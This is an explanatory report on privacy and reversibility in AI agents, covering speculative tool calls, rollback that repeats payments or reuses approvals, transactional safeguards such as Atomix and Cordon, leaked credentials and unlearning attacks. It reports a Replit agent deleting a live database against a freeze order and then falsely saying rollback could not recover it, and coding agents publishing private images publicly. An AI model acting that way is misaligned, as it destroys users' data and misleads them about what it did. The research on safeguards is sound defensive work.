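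The rise from 44% to 97% shows how much ghost calls can reveal, but it is a poor guide to how much they usually add. When a language model planned the same 30 tasks, speculation raised the score from 34% to 49%, and the margins of error overlapped. In the larger experiment, it added only 2.4 percentage points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the plans, which they no longer held constant. In these tests, the calls the agent actually used already revealed much of what Claude could infer.

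Rewriting and substitution scored lower than sending no guesses at all, but they can hide calls the agent uses as well as those it abandons. In another run of the 150 tasks, substitution sent nothing to outside services, so Claude had no requests to read. The experiment with fixed plans gives a fairer measure of substitution's effect on ghost calls, because the one call the agent used still went out. In that experiment, substitution brought the score down to about the level without speculation.

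The tasks are another reason for caution, because the researchers generated them from templates about sensitive topics and gave Claude a list that always included the right answer. Averaged over all the policies, a model's answer was close to the right topic in about 13% of cases without a list, compared with 33% with one. But a simple statistical program trained on labelled examples of similar tasks was right 65% of the time. A large search company has years of queries to learn from, so it might also do better than Claude.

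The ranking of the policies is more dependable than the percentages, since it stayed the same when two other models replaced Claude. When the agent sent its searches to DuckDuckGo, a real search engine, rewriting reduced the score from 49% to 4%. Mohammadi and colleagues also tried 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a public test set for agents. Among the 20 that involved private matters, the adversary identified the topic in 75% of cases when the software sent every guess or every read-only guess, and in none when the software rewrote requests or used a substitute.

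### The cost in speed and quality

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether protection made the agent's answers worse. A second Anthropic model judged 90 answers under each policy and rated 77% to 83% of them successful, depending on the policy. These differences were too small to separate the policies. But the outside services were simulated, so the test may not show how much a vaguer query would worsen a real search engine's results. An agent that turns out to need the original search may have to send it after all and lose the time it had gained.

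Speculation saved a modest amount of time. With DuckDuckGo, the typical task took 8.39 seconds without speculation and 7.94 seconds with it, a saving of 5.4%. Speculation with rewriting took 8.04 seconds, and with substitution it took 8.45 seconds, slightly slower than no speculation. For tasks that needed at least three calls in parallel, speculation saved 12.3% on its own, 11.3% with rewriting and 9.6% with substitution.

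Deferring unlikely guesses trades speed for privacy. The planning model estimated how likely the agent was to need each call. When the software sent every guess with at least a 30% chance of being needed, services received 5.4 calls per task and Claude identified the topic 12% of the time, which was no more privacy than having no protection. With the threshold at 90%, services received about one call per task and Claude identified the topic 6% of the time.

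The simplest protection is to stop guessing when the subject is sensitive. In the test of answer quality, the agent without speculation had the highest success rate, at 83%, and Claude identified the topic in 7% of its tasks, compared with 26% when the software sent every guess. Giving up early calls would barely slow down an agent like the one Mitra and colleagues measured, which spends nearly all its time reasoning. It would slow down a research agent that spends half its time waiting for web pages much more, so the extra work of rewriting requests makes more sense there.

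### Labels and other observers

The prototype's greatest weakness is the program that decides what is sensitive. Mohammadi and colleagues compared its labels for 394 calls with those of a stronger model. It agreed with the stronger model about destinations 73% of the time but about the contents of requests only 31% of the time, because it gave the same label to the contents of every request a tool made. That label marked the contents as revealing the user's intentions, so the prototype erred on the side of caution. A practical system would need to recognise harmless requests to avoid making many searches needlessly vague, but it could then also miss sensitive ones. When the researchers deliberately made the prototype miss about a fifth of the sensitive labels, rewriting let the adversary identify 5.8% of topics, up from 2.9% but still half the rate without protection.

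The design also requires trusting the company that runs the language model. Many agents send the user's words and every branch under consideration to a remote model before the monitor has anything to check. That company could therefore learn more than any search provider, and the monitor does not prevent this.

A developer's own logs can reveal almost as much as the services' records. An adversary who saw only tool names, rough timings, the monitor's decisions and the first 20 characters of each part of a request identified 24% of topics, while one who saw everything the services received identified 26%. Shortening log entries is therefore weak protection, particularly if the developer sends the log to another company for analysis.

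An eavesdropper on the network who saw the address of each server and the size and timing of the traffic identified 4% of topics, about the same as random guessing. But the addresses of the simulated services gave no hint of the topic. On the real web, a visit to a debt-advice site is informative even if encryption hides the page. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) examines whether an eavesdropper can reconstruct what a user asked from which sites an agent visits and in what order. A ghost call to a debt-advice site would add another visit for the eavesdropper to see, even if the agent discarded the page unread.

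## Payments, credentials and messages that a restore cannot recall

A payment or an email sends money or a message to someone else, and an agent's software cannot take it back by restoring its own state. Designers of fault-tolerant computers call this the output commit problem. A system that may later return to a checkpoint should not release output to a party that cannot be rolled back with it. Strom and Yemini addressed the problem in a 1985 paper on recovering networked computers from crashes, and Elnozahy and colleagues covered it in a 2002 survey of recovery methods. Zheng and colleagues, who surveyed 12 agent frameworks in *ACRFence*, trace the trouble with agent rollback to the same problem.

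Suppose a cash machine hands out $100, and the bank's computer crashes before saving the withdrawal. The computer restarts from a checkpoint in which the money is still in the account, but the customer has already left with the cash.

The bank can hold the cash until its computer has saved the withdrawal, so that any later restart begins from a state that includes it. The customer only waits a moment longer. Undo is harder to handle. After a crash, a computer returns to the latest state it can recover, but a user can press undo a week later and pick any checkpoint still in storage. Saving more often doesn't help with that, so a person or a rule has to declare a payment final before the software sends it.

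### A refund is a second event

Holding output is impractical when a job takes hours and other people need its intermediate results. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas for such jobs. A saga is a series of steps *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect at once, and each step has a compensating step *C* that the system can run if the job fails later. The system guarantees that what happens is either

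*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or, if the job fails after step *j*,

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁.

When a saga fails, it runs its compensations in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. It adds them to the history, where every completed transaction *T* remains.

Suppose the purchasing manager's agent pays a $500 deposit to a new supplier from an account holding $2,000. The manager objects, and the supplier refunds the money. The balance is $2,000 again, as it would have been without the agent, so judged by the balance alone, the compensation left no residue. But the bank statement has two more lines, and the supplier has a record of a customer who paid and withdrew. If an $1,800 rent payment came due between the charge and the refund, it failed for lack of funds, and the refund does not make that payment.

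### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* sorts an agent's actions by how far it can reverse them.

| Class | What reversal can achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing to reverse | Reading a file |
| Reversible | The exact earlier state | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | A state that is acceptable to the user | Cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing, or only at a prohibitive cost | A settled financial transaction |

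The top class's name, "idempotent", is a little misleading. An idempotent action normally has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, and setting a price to $10 meets that test even though it changes the price. *Revisable by Design* relies on a stricter condition, that the action changes nothing in the world. Under this condition, web searches count as actions that can be abandoned without consequence, which ignores what they disclose.

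A sent email counts as compensable here because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would call it irreversible. The two classifications use different criteria. Compensation only has to produce a result the user will accept, and a manager may well accept a correction even though the supplier has read both messages. An action's class therefore depends partly on what the user wants, and the same email could be compensable for one manager and irreversible for another.

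*Revisable by Design* also defines a reversibility ratio for a whole task:

ρ = (number of idempotent and reversible tools) / (number of tools available).

Suppose the purchasing agent can search for suppliers, read the price file, edit the price file, send email and make bank transfers. The first three of these five tools are idempotent or reversible, so ρ = 3/5 = 0.6. The ratio's main advantage is that it is easy to compute before the agent starts work.

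The ratio is much less informative about what the agent will do. *Revisable by Design* infers that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions that cannot be reversed without cost, which gives four for ten steps. This holds only if the agent uses the tools that take such actions at least in proportion to their share of the tool list. An agent that spends all ten steps searching and editing takes no such actions, while a single transfer may do all the damage in a run. The ratio also gives a $5 transfer and a $5 million transfer the same weight.

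The underlying argument is sounder than the ratio. Once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, even a better planner or model cannot satisfy the user completely. The tools cause this shortfall, so the remedy is to change them, for example by adding a way to cancel actions or postpone the irreversible steps.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, avoid averaging by scoring a planned series of actions by its least reversible step. A human author writes down in advance how each tool can be reversed and assigns it a weight between 0 and 1. For a compensable action, the score is

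*w* × (1 − loss),

where *w* is the author's confidence in the compensation and the loss reflects what it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee or an entry in an audit log. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.72. POLAR blocks anything below 0.80, so it would refuse the action. An action with a lasting external effect scores zero and brings the whole series down to zero with it.

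Refusing such actions can lower an agent's task scores. Kang and colleagues tested six models as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but the score of one stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop. Because the scores measure completed tasks and not prevented harm, we can't tell from them whether the refusals did more good than harm. Much of what customers ask for is hard to reverse, so a strict gate hinders an agent that would have handled the request correctly.

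### Restores that repeat a payment

A restore can also do new damage. Suppose the agent pays the deposit and then crashes before its framework saves a checkpoint that includes the payment. The framework restores the last checkpoint, in which the manager has approved the payment but the agent has not yet made it. The agent resumes from there and pays again.

Ordinary software has a good defence against paying twice. The program attaches a unique reference to each payment, and the bank keeps a list of the references it has processed. If the program crashes and retries, it sends the same reference, and the bank returns the earlier result instead of moving more money. The defence works only if the retry carries the same reference.

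A language model writes its request again after a restore, and the new request may differ slightly. If the model also makes up the payment reference, the bank receives one it has never seen and treats the payment as new. Both payments then look legitimate in the bank's records, which makes the duplicate hard to spot. Making the model always choose its most probable token does not guarantee the same request, because small rounding differences in the graphics processor can change which token is most probable.

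Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code's restore feature, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate references. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment despite the bank's check, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test used only one model and a checkpoint placed to expose the problem, so it does not show how often this happens to real users.

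Their survey of the 12 frameworks suggests that the problem is common. They found at least 45 reported issues in which a tool call took effect twice or a rewind left external changes in place. CrewAI users reported duplicate emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges. No framework guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. A LangGraph maintainer said it would be hard to stop the framework from rerunning steps after a restore.

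Wu and colleagues show that having the framework record a payment before making it only replaces one error with another. If the agent pays first and fails before recording the payment, the restored agent pays again. If it records the payment first and fails before paying, the restored agent sees the payment marked as done and never makes it. They built 96 workflows in both versions and forced a failure between the two operations.

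| External action | Workflows | Failed when the agent acted first | Failed when the agent recorded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

These rates apply when a failure happens at the worst possible moment. In a separate test of 1,735 ordinary runs, Wu and colleagues found only 40, or 2.3%, in which a restore lost track of an outside effect. Most of those tasks involved local files and databases, so the rate would probably be higher for agents that frequently make payments and send messages.

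To close the gap, the service that receives the payment must be able to recognise the retry. This requires a program other than the model to set the payment's reference and store it where the restore cannot erase it.

### Approvals that become usable again

A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. Many firms require a manager to approve each deletion of customer data, and the approval may be a token, a signed piece of data that is valid once. Restoring the agent to a point before it used the token gives the agent the token again and removes the record that it was used. Somebody with access to the rewind feature could then have the agent delete a different customer's data under the old approval.

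A server that checks only whether the signature is genuine accepts the token again, as happened in both of Zheng and colleagues' attempts. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every reuse. Keeping this list takes little effort, and it fully fixed the problem in the cases they tested because the agent's restore does not touch the machine that stores the list.

The same fault can occur without any AI. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys. An administrator used a single-use token to save a snapshot of the database. Restoring that snapshot brought the token back, and nobody could revoke it.

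A restore can also leave behind valid credentials that nobody tracks. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent asks a cloud service for a new access key and crashes before recording the key's identifier. The restored agent requests another key and manages only that one, while the first remains valid. In another example, the restore brings back a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. Every saved item is authentic, but the list was correct only at the time of the checkpoint. If someone on it has since left the firm, the agent sends documents to a former employee.

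Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, that would keep a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the two calls mean the same thing, ACRFence would return the recorded result instead of sending the call again. If they differ in something important, such as the recipient, it would block the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. It would also warn an agent that is about to reuse an approval.

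Zheng and colleagues had not built this system when they published the proposal, so nobody knows how often the second model would be wrong. They acknowledge that it could misjudge a call or that an attacker could deceive it. In some cases, the requests also don't contain enough information to decide. Two payments of $500 to the same supplier may be a duplicate, or the manager may have gone back and decided to order twice.

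### Transactions for agents

Several research groups have borrowed a stronger idea from databases, the transaction, which is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. Their designs differ mainly in what they let the agent do before the transaction is final.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply transactions to an agent that repairs cloud services. The agent runs its repair on the live system, in batches of up to 20 commands, after saving the state. It then computes a severity score,

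μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|,

where |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service guarantees, |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. If the score after the repair is no higher than before, the batch stands. Otherwise a separate undo agent reverses the commands in the opposite order. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues credit much of this to undo, which lets the agent try something ambitious and start again if it fails.

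Chen and colleagues prove that the severity visible between batches of commands never exceeds its starting level. The proof assumes that undo restores the saved state exactly, and STRATUS tries to ensure this by refusing any command that has no undo. It makes some destructive commands reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup location instead of deleting it. The proof also treats everything that happens during a batch as hidden. In one example, a failed repair shuts down every copy of a program, installs a bad version and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Other agents in STRATUS never see the increase, but customers who tried to use the program in the meantime would have noticed it. Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo remains difficult where an application has its own data or deals with outside services.

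Two newer systems hold back whatever they cannot reverse. In *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), a small adapter for each tool assigns the tool's actions to a class. When an agent books a holiday, Atomix makes the hotel and flight reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, possibly for a fee. It queues the confirmation email and tells the agent only that the email is waiting. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and deletes the email unsent.

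Atomix also has to decide when a transaction is safe to finish, since several agents may be working on the same order. It gives each transaction *T* a number *e*(*T*) and keeps a marker for every resource *r*, such as a customer's order, showing how far the earlier work on it has been settled. The transaction can finish only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*)

for every resource it has read or changed. Without this protection, four agents making conflicting changes to shared orders left about five inconsistencies per run. With it, they left none in 100 runs.

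Mohammadi and colleagues then used a real mail service to test emails that the system should have cancelled. The tests covered five causes of cancellation, including a failed tool, a timeout and a branch that the agent rejected.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and run again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
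| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not avoid mistaken emails by blocking everything. The saga's result is expected given the output commit problem, because no compensating step can unsend an email. Two older database techniques also sent none by mistake, but each needed 30 to 50 lines of email-specific code, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. The last row matters most in practice, because the protection depends entirely on a programmer's label, and a wrong label let through more than half of the emails.

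Atomix handled ordinary failures little better than returning to a checkpoint and running again. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail in simulated shop tasks, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and the checkpoint method completed 16. Holding output showed an advantage only where an effect was irreversible.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's whole task before releasing anything. The agent edits copies of files, its outgoing messages wait in an outbox, and the system records how each result led to the next. In the paper's example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message for a team chat. Each step looks harmless on its own, and a filter that searches the message for the key may miss a reworded version. Cordon can trace the message back to the log and stop it from being sent.

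The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows they had written, each ending in a harmful effect. An unprotected agent carried out all 45. Versions of existing defences, such as output filters and checks on single tool calls, stopped 14 in time, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around risks that become visible over a whole task, and Cordon is built to check whole tasks. The result therefore confirms that Cordon works as intended, but doesn't show how well it would handle other risks.

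In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon's undo restored local files without leaving any differences. It took a median of about four milliseconds, and the agent could continue its task every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could not continue in any trial. With an added command that deletes leftover files, Git succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, but it still failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions.

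Cordon's protection also takes time. The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when a person approved every risky step. When the person rejected those steps, the average was 23.6 seconds because Cordon ended the tasks early.

If Cordon crashes while sending a message, it resends the message only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the case for a person to review. This is a reasonable response to the dilemma Wu and colleagues describe, since a person can phone the supplier and ask whether the money arrived.

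### What the queue cannot hold

Neither Atomix nor Cordon can control external actions that bypass them, such as a plugin sending data without declaring it. Once a message has left, both rely on compensation and record-keeping. Atomix also lets reversible actions go out immediately, so if it later cancels a hotel reservation, the hotel has already seen it.

Neither system alone can ensure that several irreversible effects either all happen or don't happen at all. Suppose the manager approves the queued deposit and confirmation email. Atomix sends them one after the other, so if the payment succeeds and the email keeps failing, the transaction is left half finished. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can prevent this. The bank and the mail service would have to share a protocol in which each promises to act before either does, and most services don't offer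 one.

Holding also fails when the agent needs an answer to continue. The purchasing agent emailed the supplier to learn how much notice the contract requires. If the email stays in the outbox until the task is complete, the answer never comes and the agent cannot finish. The manager has to release the email early, which puts it outside the transaction. The same is true of a request for a quote, a negotiation or a payment needed for the next step. Holding works best for effects that come at the end of a task, such as the holiday confirmation, but a good deal of office work has effects that must happen earlier.

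A single task may change a folder of files, a database and a web service, which keep versions in different ways or not at all. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet studied how to roll back such a mixture together. It proposes tagging each tool call with an identifier for its task, then restoring a snapshot where a system keeps versions and using compensation where it does not. It leaves open when software should roll back and when it should let the agent repair a half-finished job.

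### Rollback in research and in use

*Always-On Agents* reports, based on 435 works, that researchers have focused more on how agents store and retrieve state than on how to recover it. The works are a selection of research on stored state, not a count of products, and undo features are much more common in coding tools.

An agent's recovery feature may not work when needed. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects public reports of people using recovery features in 38 coding agents and other agent platforms. Of 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and ten were unclear. Rollback fully recovered the work in one of the 15 reports that involved it. A user of the coding agent Aider lost their own unsaved work when they undid a bad edit. In another agent, Kilo Code, undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents.

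People mostly write such reports when something breaks, and 98 of the 128 rest only on GitHub issues, so the figures are not failure rates. Language models also did the initial sorting, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The count of features is less open to this reporting bias. None of the 38 products offered compensation for an agent's outside actions. Two had some form of cleanup, but it only removed records that the framework had written. Of 12 research systems built for recovery or reliability, 11 had no public report of use outside tests.

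A restore can still work well for data. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that a rollback could not recover the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and the records came back. The rollback probably overwrote little newer work, because he had ordered a freeze.

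The restore could not undo the time the application had spent without data, or the agent's false report, which Lemkin had acted on and described in public. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent experimenting with a development database could not delete a live one.

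## Copies that outlast deletion, and deletions that draw notice

Lemkin needed to restore data he had lost. When an agent publishes something by mistake, its owner instead needs other people's copies deleted. The owner can take down the original but has no control over those copies.

Suppose the purchasing manager's agent puts the new price file in a public repository so a colleague can check it. A repository is a project folder that a hosting service such as GitHub stores along with its earlier versions. The file also contains an access key, a long password that lets the firm's software log in to a supplier's ordering system. The manager notices and makes the repository private. The public link stops working, but by then automated programs may have copied the prices and the key.

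### Minutes to the first outside use

Researchers measure how fast this happens by planting decoy keys and recording every attempt to use them. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test with 75 repositories, each containing a working key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Codatus, which plans to sell alerts for this kind of mistake, made each repository public for a set time between 60 seconds and 12 hours, then made it private again. The earliest outside use of any key came after six minutes, and most first uses came at around eight.

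No outsider used a key from the 15 repositories that were public for only a minute. Fifteen repositories are too few to show that a minute of exposure is safe. If outsiders used keys from one in ten such repositories, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no misuse in a sample of 15. In an older Comparitech test, *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, the first misuse came sooner than any that Codatus recorded.

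Outsiders used Codatus's keys 139 times, and 38 of those uses came after the repository was private again. A single operation made 126 of the 139 uses. It kept checking for a day that the keys worked and did nothing else. Only one visitor went further and listed the machines and databases in the account behind a key. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, found the keys in nine repositories and emailed a warning.

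The test recorded only the use of keys, so it would not have detected a program that copied the other files and ignored the key. Copying may therefore have begun before the sixth minute. The experimenter, who posts as peternovakdev, thinks the watchers follow GitHub's public activity feed and scan whatever appears there.

How quickly outsiders use an exposed key also depends on the hosting service. When the company Truffle Security put decoy keys on three services, outsiders used the GitHub key 43 times in the first hour and the GitLab key twice. Nobody used the Bitbucket key in 48 hours. An owner who exposes a key on a quieter site has a better chance of catching the mistake in time, but usually can't confirm that nobody copied the key.

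### Where the copies stay

Some copies remain with the hosting service. A programmer who publishes a key by mistake often deletes the latest version from the project's history. Later downloads of the project don't include the key, but GitHub still shows the deleted version to anyone who has its identifier. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov found a version still available ten years after its deletion. He suspects that GitHub keeps everything because features such as code review depend on old versions. Truffle Security's *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets* puts the number of deleted versions that remain public in the tens of millions.

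Brizinov searched the versions that people had deleted since 2020 and found thousands of keys that still worked. One gave full control over every repository of Istio, which many companies, including Google and IBM, use to manage traffic between programs. Anyone with the key could have added malicious code to Istio. Istio's team revoked the key soon after he reported it.

Other users also make copies. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in one marketplace. Skills are packages of instructions and code that people download to give an agent a new ability. The study found 520 skills that leaked credentials such as passwords and keys, and 83 of those skills did so on purpose. In 107 skills, developers had written credentials directly into the files. After the researchers reported the leaks, developers fixed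 91.6% of these cases, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. A fork is a copy of a project that someone else develops separately, so deleting something from the original does not delete it from the fork.

Malicious code spread in the same way. One harmful program turned up in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names, so a search for a single name could miss many copies.

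Of the 520 skills that leaked credentials, 352 printed sensitive values while running, often because a programmer had forgotten to remove a line used for testing. Some of these also had credentials written into their files. On an ordinary computer, a printed key might appear only on the owner's screen. Agent frameworks also add printed output to the model's context, so anyone who can question the agent may be able to get the key out. If the company that runs the model logs requests, the key may be in those logs too.

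AI assistants can also answer from copies that a search engine has kept. Lasso, an AI security company, found that Microsoft's Copilot could reveal the contents of one of Lasso's own private repositories. According to TechCrunch, the company then listed repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 but that their owners had since deleted or made private. In a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Lasso said that 20,580 of them were still accessible through the cache of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They belonged to 16,290 organisations and contained more than 300 keys and other secrets.

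Lasso notified Microsoft in November 2024, and Microsoft restricted public access to Bing's cache in January 2025. Unlike deleting a copy, restricting access protects its contents only while the restriction lasts. Lasso's figures show what people could have obtained, but not how many people requested it.

### Making the copies worthless

An access key is useful only because a server accepts it. When the owner revokes the key, the server stops accepting it, and every copy becomes useless, including those the owner will never find. Revocation therefore works without the owner having to recall the copied information.

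Many owners remove an exposed key from view but don't revoke it. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the code of about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months, and in one case for five years. The researchers then wrote to the owners, recommended both removal and revocation, and checked what happened.

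| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still visible on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The two rows start from different totals, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks. After two weeks, the number of visible keys had fallen by half, but the number of working keys by only about a quarter. More keys still worked than were visible, so some owners had taken a key down without revoking it. Anyone with an old copy of the page could still use the key.

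By day 172, many keys were visible on the websites again. Demir and colleagues think the owners had republished them by accident, since the number of working keys continued to fall. The situation was safer than in the second week, even though more keys were visible, because more of them no longer worked.

Owners sometimes have a reason to delay revoking an exposed key. If several programs share it, revoking it breaks all of them until someone installs a replacement. Some owners may also misjudge what a key can do. One developer, who wrote software for radio transmitters in drones and toys, told the researchers that an exposed key could only read public projects, but it gave full control. The developer revoked it, reviewed the change history and found no sign of tampering.

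Leaked credentials can keep working for years. GitGuardian reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that more than 64% of the leaked credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. It also counted 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, a rise of 34%, and found that code written with AI help leaked secrets at twice the usual rate.

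Automatic revocation can partly protect exposed keys. In the Codatus test, GitHub reported each exposed key to AWS as soon as the repository went public, and AWS then removed the key's most dangerous permissions. This protected even the repositories that were public for only a minute. But AWS took 4.5 to 9 hours to act, while the first outsider took six minutes.

Revoking a leaked key prevents only its future use. The 119 working GitHub keys that Demir and colleagues found gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private, so one leaked key can lead to many further disclosures. Anyone who had downloaded those repositories before the owner revoked the key would still have the copies.

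### Information that nobody can revoke

Demir and colleagues also found keys to a system that held a US state's records on threatening behaviour by schoolchildren. The organisation that ran the system revoked the keys, but this would not have helped a child whose file somebody had already read, because a child's history can't be replaced the way a key can. The same is true of a medical diagnosis, which remains accurate and sensitive even if the hospital changes its passwords.

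A business plan lies in between. The purchasing manager's firm could change its prices to make the leaked list out of date, although customers who had seen the old prices might use them to bargain. A company whose launch date has leaked can move the launch. In such cases the owner controls some of what makes the information valuable and can reduce that value at a cost. A patient has no comparable option. Codatus draws a similar distinction between keys, which can be rotated, and code, which cannot be un-shared.

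*PixelLeak*, by the security company Glow, reports that in 2026 AI coding agents published more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub from over 300 organisations, including a leading AI company and several of the largest US firms. Glow traced the cases to ordinary requests from developers, who had asked their agents to change how a program looked and attach screenshots for a colleague to review. GitHub's website lets people attach images to a private review, but the typed commands the agents used did not, so many agents created a public repository and put the images there.

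Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and a small game. The agent's reasoning showed that it had noticed the original project was private and that the reviewer could not see images stored there. It chose a public repository so that the reviewer could see the images and no extra files would end up in the project, but it did not consider keeping the images confidential.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of an internal billing screen showing a utility company's records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents adopted the workaround as a skill within a week and published over a thousand images and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

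The companies were poorly placed to remove these images. In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, where the company's security team would not normally look. The manufacturer's screenshots were still public when Glow contacted the company. Rewinding the agent's session would not have removed the images, because they were on GitHub's servers. Automatic scanning is also less useful here than it was for Codatus, because scanners search text and these secrets were in pictures.

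At least one outside group, Glow's researchers, saw the billing records. Anyone could have downloaded the 13,000 images, but that total doesn't measure how many strangers downloaded. Glow advises companies to delete what they find, ask anyone with a copy to do the same, and replace any legible key. Only replacing keys works without other people's cooperation, and it doesn't protect the utility company's records or the vendor's plans.

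### What a deletion tells an observer

Deleting something can also draw attention to it. Suppose a competitor downloads the firm's list of 400 prices every day. If the agent publishes a confidential discount and the manager deletes that line the next morning, the competitor can compare the two days' lists and find the missing line. The discount might otherwise have passed unnoticed among the other 399 prices.

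Brizinov used records of deletions to search for deleted keys. GitHub's public feed shows when someone removes versions from a project's history and what they removed, and an independent archive keeps the feed. He could so go straight to the material that people had regretted publishing instead of searching all of GitHub. The unXpec attack exploited a similar weakness in processors by inferring a secret from how long a cleanup took.

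A perfect deletion can still reveal what it deleted. Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of *n* employees, *m*. One employee withdraws from the survey, and the firm publishes a new average, *m*′. Anyone who has seen both can calculate that employee's salary, *x*:

*x* = *n* × *m* − (*n* − 1) × *m*′.

Suppose ten employees in a survey have an average salary of $50,000, and after one withdraws, the remaining nine average $48,000. Anyone who still has the old average can work out that the employee who left earns $500,000 − $432,000 = $68,000. The new average is exactly what it would have been if that employee had never taken part, so it contains no trace of the salary. If the employee had stayed in the survey, nobody could have worked out the salary from the average alone.

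Machine unlearning creates the same situation for AI models. It removes the influence of a particular training example, for instance when a patient withdraws a medical record. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without that record. An observer who can query the model before and after the removal can compare the two versions.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) was the first study of how removing a record from a trained model can leak information about that record. It used membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the record, or something close to it. With a hospital's model, the attack can reveal that the hospital used a patient's data and then removed it. That could be sensitive if, for example, every patient in the data had the same disease.

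The attacker submits the record to both versions of the model, and each returns a probability for every possible answer. The attacker then summarises how the two sets of probabilities differ. A separate program, trained on examples of such differences, uses this summary to predict whether the first version was trained on the record and the second was not. A model often gives its top answer a higher probability on examples it was trained on, so that probability tends to drop once the record is removed.

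The study tested the attack on five real datasets. In several cases the attack identified the deleted record more reliably than an ordinary membership attack on the original model, so the deletion had made the patient's privacy worse. The difference was greatest for models that generalise well. Such models respond in much the same way to examples they were trained on and to new ones, which gives an attacker little to go on if only one version is available. An attacker with both versions can see what changed when the record was removed.

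An operator may not be able to hide one deletion among others, because the attack also worked when the operator deleted several records together, when there were other versions in between, and when new records were added at the same time.

The study also proposed four defences, including returning only the model's answer and not its probabilities. However, the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a later attack that needs only the answers. The attacker repeatedly submits the record to both models, adding noise until their answers change. The amount of noise needed to change a model's answer is a rough substitute for its confidence. The survey also covers reconstruction attacks, in which the attacker tries to recover the deleted data itself, as in the salary example.

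People who never asked for a deletion can lose privacy too. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) uses the versions of a model from before and after unlearning to identify records that are still in the training data. Three existing attacks did slightly better against the later version than against the original, and an attack that used both did much better than any of them.

### Limiting the comparison in advance

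Differential privacy limits what either version can reveal by adding random noise during training. A training method *M* satisfies it at level ε if, for any two sets of data *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible resulting models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

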